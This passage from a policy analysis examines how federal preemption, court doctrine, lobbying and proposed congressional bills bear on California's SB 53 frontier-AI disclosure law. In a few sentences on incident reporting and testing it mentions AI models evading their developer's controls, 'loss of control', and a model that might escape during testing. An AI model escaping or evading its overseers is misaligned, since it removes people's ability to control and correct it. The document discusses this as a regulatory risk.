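President Trump then acted without Congress. A draft executive order had called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". The final order, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, criticizes only Colorado's law by name, as the text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows. It gave federal agencies several tasks:

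- The Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband funds.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
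- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

The Commerce list and the FCC standard are the parts most likely to affect SB 53, a disclosure law. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, had a formal role in almost every step. Officials had to consult him on which laws to challenge, which to list as onerous and what the two commissions should do.

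The task force began work in January 2026. On April 24, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law, arguing that it violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says this appeared to be the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. No court ruled on the argument, because Colorado replaced the law in May with a weaker one based on notice requirements. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original.

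The equal protection argument doesn't obviously apply to SB 53, which isn't about discrimination. No federal lawsuit over SB 53 had been reported by early December 2026. The order also didn't stop states from legislating. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press that by June states were regulating AI more than before, though with narrower laws.

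The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the administration presented to Congress in March, calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and would forbid states to regulate AI development. States could still enforce general laws against fraud, protect children and decide where data centers go. Sacks prepared the recommendations with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, days before his own term expired, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026).

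The framework contains no federal counterpart to SB 53. It asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies can understand frontier models and plan for their risks, in consultation with developers, but it doesn't propose that developers publish safety frameworks or report incidents. It also opposes creating a new federal body to regulate AI. If Congress followed it exactly, the effect on the regulation of catastrophic risk would be close to that of a permanent moratorium.

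The line between regulating AI development and enforcing general law is also less clear than the framework implies. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A company in OpenAI's position could argue that such a case regulates development, while the state could answer that it is enforcing laws that apply to every business. Congress would need to settle this in the text of any federal ceiling on state AI laws.

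### What the Constitution allows

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but an executive order instructs federal officials and can't cancel a state statute. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that for the task force to displace a state law, the Commerce Department must refer the law, the Justice Department must sue and a court must block enforcement. Companies have to comply with the law until then.

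Federal agencies can preempt state law only if Congress has given them the power to do so. In July 2026, the FTC sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FCC would face a similar difficulty, since its powers concern communications by wire and radio, which have little to do with assessing a model for catastrophic risk.

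Congress has much more power. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told The New Republic that preemption usually comes with a comprehensive federal scheme, and that a ban on state laws without one would end up in court. It probably would, but Congress has passed a similar ban before. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Thierer cites as a model, stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access and did not create a federal tax in their place.

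Without a new federal statute, opponents of state laws rely heavily on the dormant Commerce Clause. Under this doctrine, courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. Under a test from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, courts strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

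The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, and most of the affected farmers were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban. It reasoned that farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. Higher compliance costs alone weren't enough to invalidate the law. Four justices would have let the challenge proceed, citing a 9.2 percent increase in costs and effects on farmers who sold nothing in California. All nine rejected a rule that would almost automatically strike down state laws with effects elsewhere.

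Frazier thinks AI is different from pork because "a pig is a pig", while a state's training rules change the model itself. Perault and Ramaswamy add that a developer can't keep a separate supply for one state. If it publishes a model's weights, it can't prevent anyone in California from using them, so it can't leave the state's market either. They also note that courts still sometimes strike down state laws for regulating conduct outside the state, as a federal appeals court did in 2025 with a Minnesota law on drug prices.

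These arguments are weaker against SB 53 than against the laws they were written about. SB 53 doesn't tell a developer how to train a model, so the model can be the same everywhere. A company can't confine its published framework to California, but publishing it nationwide costs almost nothing extra. The law's weakest point is its reach. It defines a frontier developer by what the company trained, without mentioning where, so a company with few ties to California could object to having to comply.

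Legal scholars disagree about how far a state's power extends. Frazier holds that it ends at the border, but cites the law professor Mark Rosen, who argues that each state can set the limits of its own regulatory power. After *Ross*, a challenger would probably need evidence that the law heavily burdens interstate commerce. Publishing documents that many companies already produced looks like a small burden compared with the possible benefit of avoiding mass casualties, although the challenger could reply that disclosure does little to avoid them.

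The First Amendment may pose a greater threat to SB 53. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* reports that the task force has been considering a challenge to the law as compelled speech, and describes such theories as powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in application. Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts. They are more skeptical of laws that make a company give its opinion on a contested subject, and federal appeals judges in California have already ruled against some disclosure laws for social media. A court might uphold some of SB 53's duties and strike down others, because an incident report looks factual, while a company's assessment of whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe is partly a judgment.

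### Money and public opinion

The companies that oppose state laws have also spent money on elections. The New Republic reported that leaders at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI backed a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, with $100 million to fight regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, in February 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes the November results as a "blue tidal wave" at both federal and state levels. Such a national swing makes it hard to tell how much either side's money achieved.

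The New Republic calls state AI laws "overwhelmingly popular" and attributes the 99–1 vote to that popularity. The vote is poor evidence of public opinion, given how the compromise collapsed. Polls can also mislead, depending on their wording. A person might reasonably agree both that the country needs one national standard and that states should be free to protect their residents, since a federal floor offers both. To find out whether people want a federal ceiling, a pollster would have to ask whether Congress should cancel stricter state laws, and say what would replace them.

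The elections had a clearer effect on the options in Congress. Democrats will control the House from January 2027. Broadband Breakfast reports that the leading House bill, which would have barred some new state duties on developers, is being rewritten to protect stronger state laws.

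## What Congress could enact, from disclosure rules to release approval

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

The simplest option for Congress is to copy SB 53 into federal law. Anthropic proposed something similar in July 2025, before SB 53 passed. Its proposal would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card for each model, and made it illegal to lie about whether they followed the framework. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 that September, it said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws. It argued that without a legal duty to disclose, competition could push labs to cut back their safety programs. It also wanted developers to publish more detail about their tests, and regulators to have the power to update the rules.

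By June 2026, Anthropic no longer thought disclosure was enough and used its Advanced AI Framework to call on governments to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation" (Quartz, 2026). Under this proposal, developers would have to undergo independent evaluation, maintain security programs and publish regular risk reports, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as its own proposal.

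In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds for casualties or damage, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Independent evaluators would test the models, and labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. The draft would also have preempted some state laws. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine and that the leak put the company on the defensive.

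Anthropic's critics had questioned its motives long before the leak. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an established company shapes regulation to its own advantage. He also blamed Anthropic for state rules that he said were hurting startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that SB 53 exempts smaller companies.

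Amodei's reply is convincing about SB 53. Sacks's charge is stronger against rules with high fixed costs, such as licensing, and against letting a company help write the test for when the government may stop it. But a rule that benefits Anthropic could still be a good one. Amodei appealed to Congress again in a recent public letter. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

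OpenAI's position has shifted further. In March 2025, it asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That August, it urged Newsom to treat companies that had made certain federal or European safety commitments as complying with California's rules. By June 2026, it was proposing a federal framework with severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and safety conditions on government purchases, and two months later it asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the framework's requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist.

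### Trading state power for a national rule

Under proposals that combine federal duties with preemption, industry gets one national rule, the public gets duties that the government can enforce, and states give up some of their power to regulate AI.

Federal preemption would benefit developers mainly by stopping states from passing new laws. The California, New York and Illinois laws are already similar, so replacing them with one federal version would spare developers little beyond duplicate reports, fees and perhaps Illinois's audits. They would benefit much more from blocking the stronger rules in California's November plan.

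Anyone in the country can already read the documents that California makes companies publish, which limits what the public would gain from a federal copy of SB 53. The federal version would clearly cover developers with few ties to California, and opponents couldn't challenge it under the dormant Commerce Clause. But it would do little about the risks that SB 53 doesn't control.

States would lose the ability to respond when Congress doesn't. California planned stronger rules after the Hugging Face incident. In mid-September, House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

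A federal rule could become outdated while still blocking state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. It would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the computing threshold for frontier models but not lower it. If more efficient training produced equally dangerous models below the threshold, the under secretary couldn't bring them under the law. States couldn't impose new disclosure duties on their developers either, because the preemption clause covers developers of AI models of any size.

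A sunset, which ends preemption on a set date, would limit the damage from a weak or outdated rule. The earlier Great American AI Act draft would have preempted state laws for three years. But states couldn't respond to new dangers during that time, and Congress could extend the preemption, as it did with the Internet Tax Freedom Act's three-year ban, which became permanent in 2016.

A federal floor would fix the problem more completely, but developers would not get the single rule they want. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* suggests a compromise. If Congress passed a strong federal framework, it could preempt state rules only on the tasks the framework covers, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. This would resolve conflicts between technical tests while letting states address dangers that Congress had overlooked.

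### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would preempt state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to join him.

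The draft would have applied SB 53's framework requirement to developers above the same revenue threshold and fined violators up to $1 million per day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office saying the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws and create standards for audits and whistleblower protection. The draft would still have let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules.

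But the draft's preemption clause covered much more than catastrophic risk. It applied to any state law specifically regulating the development of an AI model, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake". The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

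The sponsors turned the draft's frontier AI provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, gives its number as H.R. 9925. It includes most of SB 53's duties but has no whistleblower section. It also improves on SB 53 in several ways:

- **Incident reports:** Developers would have to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face incident would almost certainly have counted.
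- **Coverage:** The heavier duties would apply to developers that, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A startup that spent $2 billion and earned $60 million would be covered, although SB 53 exempts it from most duties.
- **Audits:** Those developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks.
- **Independent verification:** Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. It would report at least every six months.
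- **Emergency powers:** The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

One of the main objections to SB 53 is that a company can comply by following a weak framework. The outside verifiers would address this by judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier recommended a change, the developer would have to explain in writing how it planned to respond, but the federal bill doesn't expressly require it to make the change. If the danger became imminent, the verifier would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

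Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. The bill would preempt "new substantive obligations" on disclosure, audits and incident reporting, with no end date. A court might have to decide whether SB 53's existing duties count as "new". The bill would probably preempt California's plans for independent testing and wider incident reporting, but the state's baseline safety standards and emergency shutdown power might survive because the preemption clause doesn't mention them.

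If the bill had become law on January 1, 2027, preemption would have begun immediately, but developers wouldn't have needed a federal framework or compliance audit until January 2028. Representative Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* quotes the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill but wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but noted flaws.

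### The proposals that go further

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in court. The lead negotiators were Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Their draft would preempt state AI laws, but they had not published its text by mid-September.

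*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

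In the table, a dash means that published summaries don't describe the provision.

| Proposal | Disclosure duties | Audits or testing | Binding safety standards | Power to block a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | SB 53's frameworks and whistleblower protection | Audits | — | — | Preempts laws on model development for three years |
| Original FRONTIER Act | Most of SB 53's duties, without whistleblower protection | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Minimum contents for frameworks only | In an emergency | Preempts new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
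| Senate draft | — | Testing, with the tester in dispute | Duty to design against catastrophic risk | Yes | Preempts state AI laws |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | — | Independent verifiers | None | Yes | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | — | Independent verifiers | Approval needed before release | Yes | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act draft | — | Government evaluators inside companies | Set by government | Yes | Leaves stronger laws in place |

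The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies release them or use them internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

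An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) takes a similar approach to testing. It would require the most powerful AI developers to submit their models to an Energy Department program before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September, the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it.

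None of the three latest proposals includes preemption, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan had faced an advertising campaign in her state over preemption, and many safety groups had asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Democrats' victory in the House probably also reduced the pressure to offer Republicans preemption in return for their votes.

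There are also good policy reasons to leave stronger state laws in place. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so a broad ceiling could prevent California from setting its own when there are no federal ones to replace them. The SAFE AI Act would set federal standards, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so a ceiling that began immediately would leave a long gap.

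### Objections to licensing and delay

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give the government a chance to prevent harm, while an incident report usually comes after something has gone wrong. But if officials don't know how to measure a danger, they may approve an unsafe model or hold back a safe one. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is strongest against licensing, which could favor large companies that can afford the process.

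Approval before release would also do little about models that developers use only internally, such as the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face incident. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment address more of this risk, although a model could still escape during testing.

Another objection to licensing is that officials could use it to punish a company they dislike, but they can already restrict models without a licensing law. Anthropic has reported that the US government used an export control directive to suspend all access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. A statute could make the government's use of this power more predictable by setting criteria, deadlines and a right to appeal.

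The original FRONTIER Act shows how Congress could limit such a power. A provisional emergency order would normally last up to 45 days, and the developer could request a hearing within the first 10 days. A final order would last 90 days unless the commerce secretary made a new finding to renew it. Neither the president nor any other official could use another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But courts generally couldn't review an order until it became final, so a mistaken one could keep a model off the market for weeks.

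Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the testing system would not exist yet. The government would need the time to hire evaluators and write standards. The original FRONTIER Act would be little faster. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would then have a year to hire one after the first suitable verifier was licensed. Congress could shorten the wait by requiring incident reports and disclosure first, while the new agency prepared its tests.

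### The voluntary alternative

On September 29, 2026, without waiting for Congress, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, and Illinois's audit requirement begins a year after the Accord's deadline for hiring auditors.

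The Accord is quick and can change without a vote in Congress. But there is no federal AI safety law to stop a company from leaving it or choosing an undemanding auditor. ARI (2026) had already objected in its September letter to the Senate that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". The Accord also can't preempt state law, so SB 53 still applies to its signatories.

### What the next Congress could change

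None of these proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Great American AI Act and SAFE AI Act are only discussion drafts. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, so supporters of any proposal would then have to introduce it in the new Congress.

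Democrats will then control the House's committees and agenda, which improves the prospects for a federal floor there. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if his party won the House, according to Solender. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. In mid-September, he dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". He signed the Accord two weeks later, but the three latest proposals conflict with his administration's March framework on a new federal regulator and on state laws.

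A bill would therefore need substantial Republican support. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor so far. Trahan is still talking with Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has sought to preempt state AI laws from the start, so his support may depend on restoring some form of preemption.
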